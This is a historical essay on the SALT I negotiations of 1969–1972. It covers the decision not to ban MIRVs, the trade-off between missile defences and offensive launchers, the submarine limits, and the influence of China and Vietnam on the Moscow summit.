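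Smith believed that each country already had enough missiles to retaliate and that neither was trying to get a first-strike capability. The United States would stop the Soviet build-up, then about 150 ICBMs a year. If the Soviet Union built no further defences, the threat that officially justified American MIRVs would not develop. Smith told the National Security Council that an agreement that left some weapons uncontrolled would only "divert the arms race into the permitted channels".

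The State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting* record a June argument about the plan. Kissinger chaired the group, which reviewed papers before they went to the council. Major General Royal Allison, speaking for the Joint Chiefs, said that banning MIRVs or their testing meant controlling technology, which was neither feasible nor desirable. The Chiefs also doubted that negotiators could define a bomber. A freeze on the number of bombers, for example, would not stop the United States from arming them with long-range missiles.

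Smith replied that arms control made no sense without control of technology, and cited the 1963 test ban as a successful example of such control. An agreement that left technology unrestricted would allow the arms race to continue, perhaps at greater expense. He also argued that the United States had said since 1946 that it wanted arms control but could not trust the other side without inspection. Now that it could verify much by itself, the government had to decide whether it still wanted an agreement.

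Jack Smith of the CIA thought the plan, a complete freeze, would be the easiest option to verify because any activity would look suspicious. Laurence Lynn, on Kissinger's staff, thought this would also be a problem, because the Americans would worry about every ambiguous Soviet action and could not respond without breaking the agreement themselves.

ACDA had estimated that 79 per cent of American ICBMs would survive a first strike in 1978 under the freeze, compared with 44 per cent without any agreement. William Hyland, another member of Kissinger's staff, noted that Safeguard might keep the 44 per cent figure up, whereas Spurgeon Keeny of ACDA thought that it could fall further. Gerard Smith calculated that if the Soviet Union cheated by secretly adding 300 ICBMs, the Americans could still inflict more than 40 per cent casualties in retaliation. These estimates depended on guesses about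 Soviet accuracy nine years ahead, but ACDA's case seems to have rested on more than general goodwill.

Kissinger called the paper very good and said it led to the conclusion that the agreement would give the United States a net advantage, which might make it hard to negotiate. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, his adviser on the Soviet Union, found the plan "intriguing", and by Kieninger's account both he and Lynn came to endorse it. Even Laird acknowledged in late June that a MIRV ban was in the American interest, although he had changed his mind by September. The Joint Chiefs did not share his June view. In another of the State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting*, Allison repeated that the two most comprehensive options were militarily unacceptable.

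Nixon had already dismissed the plan as "a gimmick" at the June meeting of the National Security Council. He compared it to a ceasefire in Vietnam, useful for propaganda but not serious, and predicted that neither country would negotiate on that basis. He did not let Smith propose it to the Soviet delegation. On 21 July he instructed Smith to explore Soviet intentions in the first phase of the talks without presenting the full range of arrangements that Washington might consider.

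Smith tried again before the delegations met in Helsinki in November. He wrote to Kissinger that only a suspension of MIRV testing might seem to the Soviets an adequate return for stopping their own missile programme. But Nixon had told Kissinger in October that MIRVs were the one issue on which he really did not want to give way, and the delegation could neither raise the subject nor ask for Soviet views. The Soviet delegation did not formally raise it either before the session ended on 22 December. Smith thought they might have been waiting for Congress to force the Americans to talk about it.

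Senator Brooke had campaigned for a moratorium since writing to Nixon in April 1969. The Senate eventually passed his resolution, which called for an immediate suspension of the deployment of all offensive and defensive strategic weapons, by 72 votes to 6. The Senate had divided almost evenly over funding Safeguard in August 1969, but the resolution was easier to support because it did not bind the president or require senators to cancel anything. It still made it awkward for Nixon to enter the next round of talks without a proposal on MIRVs.

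### What satellites and radars could see

In March 1970 Ronald Spiers, who ran the State Department's politico-military bureau, recommended that the delegation keep open the option of a MIRV ban. He explained that a ban on deployment alone would not work because satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile. Inspectors would have to examine missiles chosen at random, which Moscow would almost certainly refuse.

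A flight test was much harder to hide. The missile had to fly a long way over a test range and release its warheads towards separate targets, and American radars could follow them. No commander would want to rely on a MIRV that had never flown, so a ban on tests would make secret deployment less useful. Spiers wanted the ban to cover repeated "confidence" tests of a finished weapon as well as development flights. He also wanted it to cover every kind of multiple warhead, including those that fall together on one target, because a country could use such tests as cover for learning to aim warheads separately. Each country would announce its permitted missile tests in advance and hold them on agreed ranges.

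Wheeler had said that the Soviet Union might test MIRVs on a medium-range missile. Spiers's broad ban would have covered such tests, provided the Americans were watching the right test ranges. A more serious limitation was that the ban had to come early, because once a country had tested its MIRVs enough to trust them, it could install them without further flight tests.

In Spiers's judgement, the United States had by March 1970 done enough testing to deploy the warheads it intended to send through Soviet defences. The State Department thought the Soviet Union had not, although the Pentagon disagreed. A test ban would therefore have stopped the Soviet Union while still allowing the United States to deploy. Spiers recognised that Moscow might refuse a ban for this reason, but he considered this a problem of negotiation rather than verification.

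Spiers's memorandum also shows that support for a ban within the State Department had limits. He was willing to start with a limited agreement on launchers and missile defences because he wanted to stop the SS-9 quickly, and he did not insist that Nixon decide about MIRVs before the talks resumed. He also thought that a ban might be incompatible with a thin defence against China. Such a defence needed large radars spread across the country, and if the Soviet Union built a similar network, the Americans would need MIRVs to be sure of penetrating Soviet defences.

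### The two offers of April 1970

On 27 March 1970, *National Security Decision Memorandum 49* (Kissinger, 1970) gave Nixon's officials two weeks to prepare four options: a limited agreement, two comprehensive agreements and one built around reductions. Only one of the comprehensive options banned MIRVs. According to Kieninger, Nixon grew bored with the discussion a few days before the talks and left the choice to Kissinger. In Vienna in April, the American delegation offered a ban, but on terms that the Soviet Union would not accept. The Soviet delegation responded by proposing its own ban.

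| | American offer | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | banned | allowed |
| Production | allowed | banned |
| Deployment | banned | banned |
| On-site inspection | required | none |

Each side's offer would have protected its own position. The United States had almost finished testing MIRVs, and under its own terms it could have kept making and storing them. The Soviet Union had not begun testing, so those terms would have stopped it from developing a MIRV at all. If the agreement had then collapsed, the United States could have put its stored warheads on missiles while Soviet engineers were preparing their first test.

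The Soviet terms would have let those engineers catch up. They would also have stopped the Americans from deploying a nearly ready weapon, while giving them no way to check that the Soviet Union was keeping its promise. David Packard, Laird's deputy, had observed the previous June that the United States could not deploy MIRVs secretly, whereas the Soviets could.

Kieninger believes that Nixon and Kissinger designed their offer to satisfy Congress and fail in Vienna. They knew that Moscow had always resisted inspectors, and allowing production made refusal even more certain. The record supports much of this, particularly Nixon's determination not to give up MIRVs. But his remarks in June 1969 suggest that he may have expected to drop the demand for inspection. He told the council to raise it and, if the Americans gave it away, to get something in return. Rogers warned at the same meeting that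 the Soviets would question American good faith. Nixon never dropped the demand in exchange for a ban.

According to the administration's own explanation in the *Special SALT Briefing Notes* of 1972, the Americans had sought to limit testing and deployment, "essentially the most verifiable activities", and the Soviets had in effect rejected this by proposing limits that nobody could check without inspectors. The complaint about the Soviet offer is fair, but deployment could not be verified without inspectors either, which was why the American offer had to include inspection.

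John McCloy, who chaired a committee that advised the president on arms control, thought the Americans should have dropped their demand for on-site inspection. His committee, ACDA, the State Department and Kissinger's scientific advisers all agreed that American intelligence could safely monitor a MIRV ban without it. In June 1970 McCloy wrote to Nixon that the American proposal could be criticized as unreasonable. He doubted that a MIRV ban could be negotiated later if the government separated it from the rest of the package.

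That summer the United States completed its tests. Moscow would no longer accept a ban on flight tests alone, which left only a complete ban on testing, production and deployment worth discussing. Smith kept pursuing a complete ban, but Nixon and Kissinger did not want one. In August 1971 Nixon told Laird and the Joint Chiefs that "we are not gonna freeze ourselves".

### Mistake or price

Kieninger calls the decision a self-defeating mistake. Nixon and Kissinger hoped to use MIRVs to restore an American advantage, but they misjudged how soon the Soviet Union would have its own, and Soviet missiles could carry more. By deploying first, the United States also lost the best thing it had to trade.

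The main objection to this judgement is that Moscow might have rejected any ban acceptable to Washington. Kieninger himself says nobody knows whether the Soviets would have accepted "Stop Where We Are". Their silence in Helsinki and their insistence on testing in Vienna suggest that they did not want to stay permanently behind in a new technology. But they never saw the offer that Smith wanted to make, and by April 1970 it was already less attractive than it would have been the previous summer, when American testing was at an early stage. The chance of agreement was probably modest even then, but Nixon refused to try.

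Nixon wanted MIRVs himself, so the Joint Chiefs did not have to pressure him to keep them, but the need for their support may also have discouraged a ban. The Chiefs had accepted Johnson's negotiating position in 1968 only when it did not require a ban, and they opposed a moratorium in 1969 because it implied trust in an unpredictable adversary. Their consent mattered because Nixon would eventually have to get a treaty through the Senate, and senators would ask for their opinion.

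Some in the Pentagon saw an advantage in the Soviet defences. In July 1970 Packard wrote to Kissinger that MIRVs would be easier to justify to Congress if the Soviet Union kept a missile defence around Moscow. Smith, by contrast, had wanted to remove the defences so that nobody would need the warheads.

### More warheads on the same launchers

Between the end of 1969 and the end of 1972, the United States increased its warheads by more than half with almost the same number of missiles and bombers, while the Soviet Union added about one warhead for each new launcher. According to the briefing notes for the Moscow summit, the planned Minuteman force would carry about 2,100 warheads, nearly double the earlier figure, and the United States could add nearly 1,000 more by converting the rest of the missiles.

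In June 1972 Kissinger assured the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the United States would keep its lead in warheads for the life of the agreement, even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs. He was probably right about the total, but ACDA worried about Soviet warheads that could destroy hardened targets, because these could threaten Minuteman even if the Americans had more warheads overall. Spiers had forecast that without limits the Soviet Union might have 4,600 warheads by the end of the decade, 3,300 of them able to destroy a hardened target.

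The Soviet Union began to deploy MIRVs in 1974 and, by Kieninger's figures, added about 500 ICBM warheads a year. Some American intelligence projections were as high as 14,000 by the mid-1980s, roughly twice what that rate would have produced. The United States had helped to create a threat to its own silos, but Podvig found that its forces as a whole were still better able to survive an attack, so it did not lose its ability to retaliate.

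Kissinger began to have second thoughts before the first Soviet MIRV was in service. In March 1973 he told Alexis Johnson, who had succeeded Smith as chief negotiator, that even equal numbers of MIRVs would not help the United States, because they would make it "a first strike world again". The following month he told Nixon that limiting MIRVs was the "central and most difficult issue" of the new negotiations, according to the Office of the Historian.

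Kissinger (1973), in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, proposed to bargain for the MIRV limits he had resisted in 1969, and offered Nixon three possibilities. The United States could stop all its MIRVs and give up Trident, its next missile submarine, if the Soviet Union deployed no MIRVs. Both countries could keep MIRVs off heavy ICBMs and put them on equal numbers of light ones. Or the Soviet Union could keep its larger number of missiles but put no MIRVs on its ICBMs, while the United States kept the MIRVs it had.

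In May, at Zavidovo, a hunting estate outside Moscow, Kissinger asked Brezhnev to accept a freeze on testing MIRVs on land-based missiles. The United States had finished its own tests three years earlier, and Brezhnev flatly refused. That August, Kissinger told the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, by telephone that the American position on MIRVs was "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward".

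## The bargain over offence and defence, 1970–1972

Once Nixon had decided to keep MIRVs, the negotiators had only launchers and missile defences to bargain over. The Soviet government wanted a treaty on defences and was content to leave missiles until later. If the talks did cover missiles, it also wanted to count the American aircraft in Europe and Asia that could reach Soviet territory. The American government wanted the Soviet Union to stop building ICBMs, especially the huge SS-9, and meant to limit Safeguard only in return.

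The United States had offered a freeze in 1964, when it was far ahead. By the end of 1970 it was about 300 ICBMs behind, and the Soviet Union was still building. Washington now wanted a freeze to stop the gap from growing, and Moscow had little reason to hurry.

### Deadlock in Vienna

Kissinger ordered four options in March 1970. The "limited" one would have let each country keep missile defences on the scale of Safeguard. The two "comprehensive" options allowed either no missile defence or a single site around the capital. The fourth called for large cuts in stages.

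In April the American delegation proposed one or two defensive sites for each country. The historian John Maurer, in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), traces this offer to an alliance of officials who disagreed about missile defence. Smith and Rogers thought any large defence would upset the balance. Laird and Packard believed American engineers could build a far better system than Soviet engineers. But after the close Senate votes of August 1969, they doubted Congress would soon pay for more than two sites, and they wanted a treaty that would hold Moscow to the same level.

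The Soviet delegation immediately accepted low limits on missile defences in principle, which weakened the American position. The Americans had meant to trade Safeguard for a halt to Soviet missile building, but they had already offered to give up most of the system. Their offer formally covered missiles too, but Moscow could now say that the two countries agreed about defences and should sign a treaty on them. In June Kissinger reported to Nixon that a limited agreement, as the Soviets defined it, meant restricting defences to what a country needed against attacks by third countries. Nixon underlined the sentence and wrote "very significant! China" beside it, according to the State Department's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*. In July Sonnenfeldt drafted a forecast so gloomy that Winston Lord, another of Kissinger's aides, said it made one wonder "why we would want to conclude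 a SALT agreement at all".

In December 1970 the Soviet government formally proposed an agreement on missile defence alone. Some American officials and outside experts wanted to accept, arguing that neither country would need extra missiles once it was sure that the other had no serious defence. Nixon and Kissinger refused, because Moscow would have got what it wanted and could have gone on building SS-9s.

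The Pentagon then made an agreement on defences harder to reach. In the summer of 1970, senators had seemed willing to pay for more sites if they protected missile fields, and Laird and Packard regretted the April offer. In 1971 they insisted on four American sites for every Soviet one. The delegations spent most of a year on this demand. The Americans eventually reduced it to two for one, but the Soviets insisted on the equal numbers that Washington had first proposed. By then Laird and Packard wanted to place thousands of small interceptors beside American silos while the Soviet Union kept only its defence of Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger decided that the Soviets would accept only equality.

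### The compromise of May 1971

Kissinger and Dobrynin had been talking privately since 1969, and on 9 January 1971 Kissinger used this back channel to offer a compromise. The United States would accept a separate agreement on missile defence if the Soviet Union started no new ICBM silos until the two countries agreed on fuller limits. The Americans would make a proposal about submarines later. Dobrynin confirmed the Politburo's agreement in principle in early February, but the final answer did not come until late April, a delay he blamed on that spring's Communist Party congress.

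Kissinger and Dobrynin then argued over the wording of Kosygin's letter. Kissinger wanted it to promise that the two governments would conclude the agreements on defence and offence "simultaneously". Dobrynin said that this was implied and that going back to the Politburo would cause ill will. Kissinger settled for recording the American interpretation in his own memoranda.

Nixon read the joint statement on television at noon on 20 May. In it, the two governments agreed to "concentrate this year" on limiting missile defences and to accept "certain measures" on offensive weapons "together with" such an agreement. Within days the Soviet delegation in Vienna said it would discuss the freeze only after it had finished negotiating the treaty on defences. When the talks moved to Helsinki in July, the delegations also disagreed about when the freeze would begin, how far each country could improve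 its missiles, and whether submarines were included. They took another ten months to settle these points.

The delay let the Soviet Union begin perhaps 90 ICBM silos that Kissinger's January offer would have ruled out. In May 1972, 91 silos were still unfinished, and given how long a silo took to build, nearly all of them had probably been started after the offer. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972) gives an American estimate that the Soviet Union was producing eight or nine missile submarines a year. At that rate it could also have started eleven or twelve submarines, with about 180 launchers, between the offer and the signing.

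### Counting submarines

The limit of 62 Soviet submarines and 950 launchers began as an American calculation. Kissinger explained it to Gromyko and Leonid Smirnov, a deputy chairman of the Soviet Council of Ministers, on 25 May 1972, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations*. The Americans believed that the Soviet Union had 41 to 43 modern "Y-class" submarines. It would have 48 if it replaced its older G-class and H-class boats, which carried three missiles each, and 62 if it also replaced its old SS-7 and SS-8 ICBMs. Kissinger had given these figures to Dobrynin, and Brezhnev later handed Kissinger a paper with the same totals.

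Both governments accepted the final ceiling but disagreed about the baseline beyond which the Soviet Union would have to retire old launchers to add new ones. The Soviets claimed 48 modern submarines, more than Kissinger believed they had. A baseline that high would have let them keep building for some time without scrapping anything, and Kissinger said the Senate would never approve such an agreement.

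Kissinger preferred to count launchers and proposed 740, including the 100 or so on older submarines. Smirnov thought this was a joke, since some of those boats ran on diesel engines. Gromyko called them "toys that produce certain sounds" and warned that if the Americans counted obsolete boats, the Soviets would have to bring up bases and aircraft again. Meanwhile, Laird's deputy, the director of the CIA and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had told Kissinger by cable that the limit must cover every type of boat, and recommended delaying the agreement if it did not.

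Just before the meeting broke up, Smirnov confirmed that the 740 launchers included those on all nuclear-powered submarines, even the old H-class. That left about 710 for modern boats, the same as the American ceiling, and Kissinger said that this "certain symmetry" would let him go to Nixon. The diesel G-class boats, with about 70 missiles, were still in dispute when they met again at 11.30 that night. Kissinger proposed to leave them out unless the Soviet Union put modern missiles on them. He told Dobrynin that he did not think anyone would bother, but that it was technically possible and he needed the sentence for his critics at home. The protocol that Nixon and Brezhnev signed the next day counts modern missiles on any type of submarine.

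### What Washington got for the larger Soviet totals

The totals were unequal because the agreement froze both forces when only the Soviet one was growing. The United States had no new ICBMs or missile submarines under construction in 1972, and even with maximum effort its next submarine could not be ready before 1978 or 1979. The summit notes include a prediction that the Soviet Union could have 80 to 85 modern submarines in five years without an agreement. A cap of 62 therefore seemed to prevent about 20 Soviet submarines without stopping anything the United States was about to build.

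Brezhnev made this gain look smaller. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he told Nixon that week that he doubted the Soviet Union could reach even 950 launchers under its current five-year plan. He was complaining about the next American submarine at the time, so he had reason to sound weak. According to the American notes, the Soviets might not have planned to build more ICBMs either, but now they could not do so for five years without breaking the agreement.

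The larger Soviet submarine force also compensated Moscow for what the agreement left out. American missile submarines operated from bases in Scotland, Spain and Guam, close to their patrol areas, while Soviet boats had to sail much further. Smirnov said his navy considered the Soviet figures extremely small for this reason, and Kissinger called the extra boats and missiles "a compensation for geographic inequality". The agreement also left out American aircraft based abroad, which the Soviet Union had wanted to include. Gromyko's warning suggests he saw the generous submarine limits as part of what Moscow received in return for dropping the subject.

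Nixon's officials knew the argument would be hard to sell. On 25 May Marshall Wright, who dealt with Congress, advised Haig not to defend the unequal numbers by saying that the Soviets had been building and the Americans had not. Kieninger quotes Wright's estimate that this would persuade only the most sophisticated 5 per cent of the public, and that the rest would ask why the United States had not been building too.

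### Two sets of negotiators

Smith's delegation returned to Vienna on 15 March 1971 with instructions that Nixon had issued four days earlier, paraphrased in the National Reconnaissance Office's *NSDM 102* (1971). The Politburo had accepted the outline of Kissinger's deal a month before, but Smith did not know that the deal existed. When Soviet negotiators in Vienna proposed something that Kissinger had already rejected, Smith could not tell that they were trying to reopen the matter.

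Kissinger told Smith the news on the morning of 19 May, the day before the announcement. That afternoon Nixon and Kissinger heard the delegation's leading members report on the talks, but did not mention the agreement. Nixon told Rogers the same day, and Rogers was clearly upset. Kissinger assured Nixon that Smith had reacted very positively, but Smith says in his memoirs, quoted by Garrity and Mahan, that he was trying to make the best of it. Smith had also pointed out that the text seemed to freeze ICBMs but not submarines, the subject that nearly held up the signing a year later.

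Smith also disputed Kissinger's claim that Moscow had made a great concession by linking offence and defence. He said the Soviets had insisted on the link from the start and had only partly abandoned it in late 1970. Kosygin's demand at Glassboro in 1967 that the two sides consider the whole arms race supports Smith's account. Kissinger had still won a commitment that the Soviet delegation was refusing to make in Vienna, although it was weaker than he told the press.

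The same confusion arose again in the last days of the Moscow talks. While Nixon and Kissinger negotiated with Brezhnev over how much each country could enlarge its silos, the delegations in Helsinki were working on the same sentence. On 25 May Gromyko withdrew wording that the Americans thought was settled. "In other words, we have wasted three hours of conversation with Mr. Brezhnev," Kissinger told him. Smirnov then said he preferred the Helsinki version, which the American delegation had formally proposed. Kissinger later explained that, while he was travelling, Haig had passed messages to the Soviet embassy without knowing all the details.

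Nixon and Kissinger maintained that they could never have reached an agreement through the normal process. The Pentagon's demand for four sites to one, which Smith's delegation had to defend for months, gives their claim some support. But Kissinger could have kept the talks secret and still included experts, and a specialist in the room in early 1971 would probably have asked about submarines.

### What Nixon wanted

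Historians disagree about whether Nixon and Kissinger were trying to stabilise the balance or to limit the kinds of competition that the United States was losing. Maurer (2022), in *Competitive arms control*, argues that one of American leaders' central aims in the talks was to steer the competition towards areas of American advantage. In May 1969 Kissinger told Nixon that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". At a briefing in June 1972 he told senators that the Interim Agreement had confined the competition to technology, where the United States had a significant advantage, but also warned that it would be extremely dangerous for either side to seek a decisive lead.

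Brendan Green also argues in *The Revolution that Failed* that American leaders competed through arms control, because they did not believe mutual vulnerability had made the nuclear balance irrelevant. James Cameron puts more weight on domestic politics in *The Double Game*. In his account, Nixon privately valued superiority but had to accept limits on missile defence because Congress and the public would not support an arms race. Francis Gavin, whom Kieninger quotes, similarly thinks that Nixon and Kissinger wanted to regain superiority but concluded that it was "simply not in the cards".

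The ABM Treaty is the hardest part of the bargain to explain as a search for advantage, because it restricted a technology in which Laird thought the United States was ahead. Maurer argues that Smith got his limits at once, while Laird and Packard kept the means to escape them later. The treaty allowed research on new kinds of defence and a small number of American interceptors. It also included a right to withdraw, which the Soviet delegation and American supporters of strict limits considered unnecessary.

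The White House tapes show that Nixon thought at least as much about political credit as about strategy. In April 1971 he said of an agreement that "in terms of our public relations, we can use something like this". In May he told Haldeman, his chief of staff, that SALT would have "a hell of an effect on this town". In 1972, weeks before the signing, he told Kissinger that he "couldn't care less about it". *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter in a biography of Nitze, concludes that the details did not matter to Nixon and Kissinger, who wanted a deal before the 1972 campaign.

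Nixon did care about one detail, the length of the freeze, which supports Maurer. At the summit Brezhnev suggested making the submarine figures permanent, then asked why the agreement should not last ten years instead of five. Nixon refused to make the figures permanent: "People can count: 950—710—the United States is behind." A five-year freeze would expire in 1977, before the next American submarine entered service, so it restrained the Soviet Union while the United States had nothing new to deploy. Brezhnev had read in the *Washington Post* that the United States planned ten of these submarines, with 24 missiles each. Kissinger assured him that, under any continuing ceiling, two of them would replace three older boats. Brezhnev still asked whether the United States wanted superiority by 1979, adding, "But frankly, we won't let you."

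## China, Vietnam and the date of the Moscow summit, 1969–1972

Nixon and Brezhnev meant to sign the arms agreements in person, so the date of the signing depended on when they could meet. Nixon wanted a summit in Moscow, but the Soviet government put him off for months. It agreed in August 1971, less than four weeks after he announced that he would visit China. It hesitated again in May 1972, when he mined the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally.

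### The quarrel between Moscow and Beijing

China and the Soviet Union became allies in 1950, but by the early 1960s their leaders were openly denouncing each other. Mao Zedong accused Khrushchev of betraying Marxism and helping the United States sell out revolutionary movements. Sergey Radchenko's *The Vietnam War and the Sino-Soviet Split* describes a contest for leadership of the communist world, in which each government tried to prove itself the more reliable ally. Khrushchev wanted better relations with the West and did not answer most of North Vietnam's requests for aid. By late 1963 few North Vietnamese leaders still sided with Moscow.

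Khrushchev's successors sent weapons to North Vietnam. When Kosygin proposed united action in Vietnam during a stop in Beijing in February 1965, Mao told him that the struggle between their two countries would last 10,000 years. China then held up trains carrying Soviet supplies and refused to open air corridors. Radchenko thinks Moscow eventually won the contest for Hanoi's loyalty, but had to join a war that it could not control. Any Soviet agreement with Washington could also seem to confirm Mao's criticism of Moscow.

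In March 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River, on their border. The fighting gave Moscow a reason to want calmer relations with the West. Radchenko (2024) writes in *Detente* that it heightened Soviet fears of China, while the prospect of trade drew Brezhnev towards France and West Germany. That October Dobrynin read Nixon a statement in which the Soviet leadership complained that American positions on China, Vietnam and other subjects contradicted the president's declared wish for better relations, according to the National Security Archive (2007).

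### A note at a concert

At the arms talks in Vienna on 30 April 1970, the chief Soviet delegate, Vladimir Semenov, proposed measures to reduce the risk of a war provoked by a third country. His only concrete example was a limit on where missile submarines could patrol, according to a footnote to *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation* (Smith, 1970). He presumably had China in mind, since the other two nuclear powers, Britain and France, were American allies.

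Semenov later handed Smith a note at a concert. In July, according to the State Department's record, Kissinger told Dobrynin that the note seemed almost to suggest an alliance between the superpowers against countries that had committed provocative acts. Dobrynin said that the delegation in Vienna had drafted the wording, that he had doubted it, and that Moscow would drop the clause if the Americans objected. But he said an agreement on provocative attack was the major political fact for the Soviet Union.

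Kissinger did not take up the proposal. He answered that so important a political matter belonged at a higher level than SALT. Nixon was already trying to approach China, and such an agreement would have made that much harder. The Soviet government did not hold up the talks over the proposal.

### What came first

According to the Office of the Historian's *A Key Point in Our Relationship*, William Hyland recalled that when Kissinger offered the SALT compromise in January 1971, he also meant to settle the dispute over Berlin while "signaling strongly to China".

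| Date | Washington and Moscow | Washington and Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| January 1971 | Kissinger offers the SALT compromise | Kissinger plans signals to China |
| February 1971 | The Politburo accepts in principle | |
| April 1971 | The final Soviet answer arrives late in the month | An American table-tennis team visits China |
| 20 May 1971 | The governments announce the compromise | Secret messages are passing through Pakistan |
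| July 1971 | | Kissinger visits Beijing in secret, and on the 15th Nixon announces that he will go |
| 10 August 1971 | Dobrynin confirms the summit | |
| September 1971 | The agreement on Berlin | |
| 12 October 1971 | The governments announce the summit | |
| February 1972 | | Nixon visits Beijing |
| 22 May 1972 | Nixon arrives in Moscow | |

Kissinger's visit to Beijing cannot explain the SALT compromise, which came seven weeks earlier. The Politburo had accepted the outline before American table-tennis players went to China, although it gave its final answer shortly after their visit. Soviet leaders had worried about China since at least 1969, so a general fear of isolation may have made them more willing to deal with Washington. But Nixon did not yet have ties with China that he could use to pressure them.

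The policy of using each communist power's fear of the other became known as triangular diplomacy. *“Playing a Game,” Finding a “Lever”*, a study of the Kissinger–Dobrynin channel, dates the policy to the contacts of April and May 1971 and emphasises that it worked more by influencing communist leaders' perceptions and emotions than by crudely playing one power off against the other.

### Why Moscow agreed to a summit

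The timing supports the view that China influenced the summit. Kissinger writes in his *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations* that Soviet leaders made a major miscalculation by making their consent conditional on progress over Berlin. While they delayed, he went to Beijing, and after the announcement relations with Moscow "moved forward rapidly". Dobrynin gave Kissinger a note on 10 August, 26 days after Nixon's broadcast. Haldeman's diary, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Between Beijing and Moscow*, records that the next morning Nixon and his aides chose 25 February for the China trip and 22 May for the Soviet trip.

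Moscow might have agreed to the summit in autumn 1971 even without the news of Nixon's trip to China, because it was getting what it had asked for on Berlin at about the same time. Moscow badly wanted the West German parliament to ratify Chancellor Willy Brandt's treaties with the Soviet Union and Poland, but parliament would not do so until the four occupying powers had agreed on access to West Berlin, which lay inside East Germany. In February 1971 Dobrynin told his foreign ministry that Nixon's chief goal was a summit with a SALT agreement in hand, and that Nixon could not be too negative about Berlin without making Soviet consent harder to obtain. The four powers reached the Berlin agreement in September.

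Dobrynin's advice also makes it harder to credit China alone. Soon after Nixon's announcement, he warned Moscow that the Americans and the Chinese would try to exploit their new relationship "in order to exert pressure on us". He recommended that Moscow continue its policy towards the United States and give Washington no reason to think it would make concessions because of China. A government following this advice could still have hurried to arrange a summit, but it would have tried not to make concessions to get one.

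Kissinger's and Dobrynin's records also disagree about how worried Dobrynin was. Kissinger wrote that Dobrynin asked for a briefing when they met on 19 July to discuss Beijing, while Dobrynin wrote that Kissinger was waiting impatiently for questions and brought up China himself. Kissinger admits that Dobrynin's reports from 1969 to 1971 mention China less often than his own and show little of the insistent concern he had described to Nixon. He suggests that Dobrynin may have reported on China through a separate channel. That is possible, but Kissinger also had a reason to stress Soviet anxiety, since it was the best evidence that his China policy was working.

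Radchenko gives China more weight than the dates of the summit negotiations suggest. He argues that Nixon's visit to China in February 1972 made Brezhnev see that he needed to engage with the United States. Brezhnev had already been committed to a summit for six months, so the visit cannot be why he invited Nixon, though it could explain why he worked so hard to make sure the meeting went ahead that spring.

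The opening to China could have damaged the arms talks. Four former ambassadors, including Thompson, Bohlen and Kohler, warned Nixon that it risked war with the Soviet Union. Nixon thought, correctly, that it would improve relations with Moscow in the long run. However, it did not persuade the Soviet negotiators to agree on the details, and the two governments needed a year after the May compromise to settle them.

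### Fighting and talking

The Vietnam War disrupted the talks less after they opened than it had in 1967. At the end of April 1970, two weeks after the delegations met in Vienna, American troops crossed from South Vietnam into Cambodia. Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet expert on the United States who was close to Brezhnev, told Kissinger on 4 May that Moscow would not break off SALT, but might have to if the bombing continued. Two days later the Soviet delegation harshly criticised the American proposals but stayed in the talks. Smith told Nixon that this was "the minimum one could expect" and a sign of serious Soviet interest. He thought the Kremlin must have been tempted to suspend the talks.

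Nixon had meanwhile hoped to use the talks to get Soviet help elsewhere. According to Tal's *SALT Begins*, he gave up this hope in the spring of 1970. Each government had tried to get concessions from the other in return for negotiating, but each wanted the negotiations too much to refuse them. Even the war between India and Pakistan in December 1971, when Nixon accused Moscow of supporting Indian aggression, did not change the plans for the summit.

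On 30 March 1972 North Vietnam used Soviet weapons to begin a large invasion of the South. On 3 April Kissinger told Dobrynin that the attack was "unquestionably aimed at complicating the situation on the eve of" the summit, although he believed Hanoi had acted without Soviet encouragement. Dobrynin repeated a warning from Brezhnev that bombing North Vietnam would spoil the atmosphere for the meeting. Kissinger flew secretly to Moscow on 19 April to discuss the war and the summit. The day after he returned, Nixon announced on television that American withdrawals and the Paris peace talks would continue, but that he would not stop the air and naval attacks on the North while its offensive lasted.

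Nixon considered cancelling the summit himself, partly because he feared that Brezhnev would cancel first. On 5 May Dobrynin met Kissinger and concluded that Nixon's wish for productive talks was keeping him from taking any particularly serious military step. On 6 May Nixon said that he couldn't care less about SALT, a remark that Kieninger quotes. On 8 May Nixon announced that he was mining Haiphong and North Vietnam's other harbours and extending the bombing.

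Nixon was ready to lose the agreements, but according to the National Security Archive, he thought the Soviets were unlikely to cancel the summit. He later told a group of congressmen that if North Vietnamese crews had been driving Soviet tanks through Hue while he was in Moscow, he could not have dealt with the Soviets on a basis of equal respect. In his view, a defeat in Vietnam would have damaged the summit more than a blockade would. *Puppet as Prince*, a journalist's account, presents the remark as an example of Nixon's belief in displaying will.

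### Two weeks in May

The most detailed account of the Soviet reaction is the CIA's *Kremlin Politics* (1972), an intelligence memorandum dated 26 May, the day of the signing. Its analysts inferred events from the movements of Soviet officials, the press and diplomatic contacts. On 11 May the Soviet government issued a noncommittal statement on Vietnam. The same day Nixon received Nikolai Patolichev, the Soviet trade minister. When reporters asked whether the summit was still on, Patolichev replied, "Was there any doubt?"

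There was some doubt in Moscow. Politburo member Alexander Shelepin postponed a trip to Norway because of "unforeseen circumstances". On 9 May the Soviet ambassador in Bonn, Valentin Falin, had appeared to withdraw Moscow's acceptance of a resolution that the West German parliament wanted to pass alongside the treaties, which delayed the vote by a week. Falin later blamed "confusion in Moscow" over the Vietnam crisis.

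The CIA dated the decision to about 15 May, when *Pravda* printed its first news of the summit preparations in a month. It found no sign of a formal Politburo meeting and thought that Brezhnev had kept the preparations going by consulting his colleagues informally. Brezhnev may have decided sooner. Pulcini's *The 1972 Moscow Summit* describes Kissinger telling Nixon on 14 May that the Soviet leaders planned to give him a hydrofoil.

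On 15 May the leaders of West Germany's opposition Christian Democrats also agreed to support the resolution, and two days later the parliament passed the treaties. The CIA thought that Brezhnev had staked more of his prestige on these treaties than on the summit. Cancelling the summit before the vote would have strengthened the Germans who argued that the Soviet Union could not be trusted. Once the treaties were sure to pass, his critics in Moscow had lost their best chance to challenge him.

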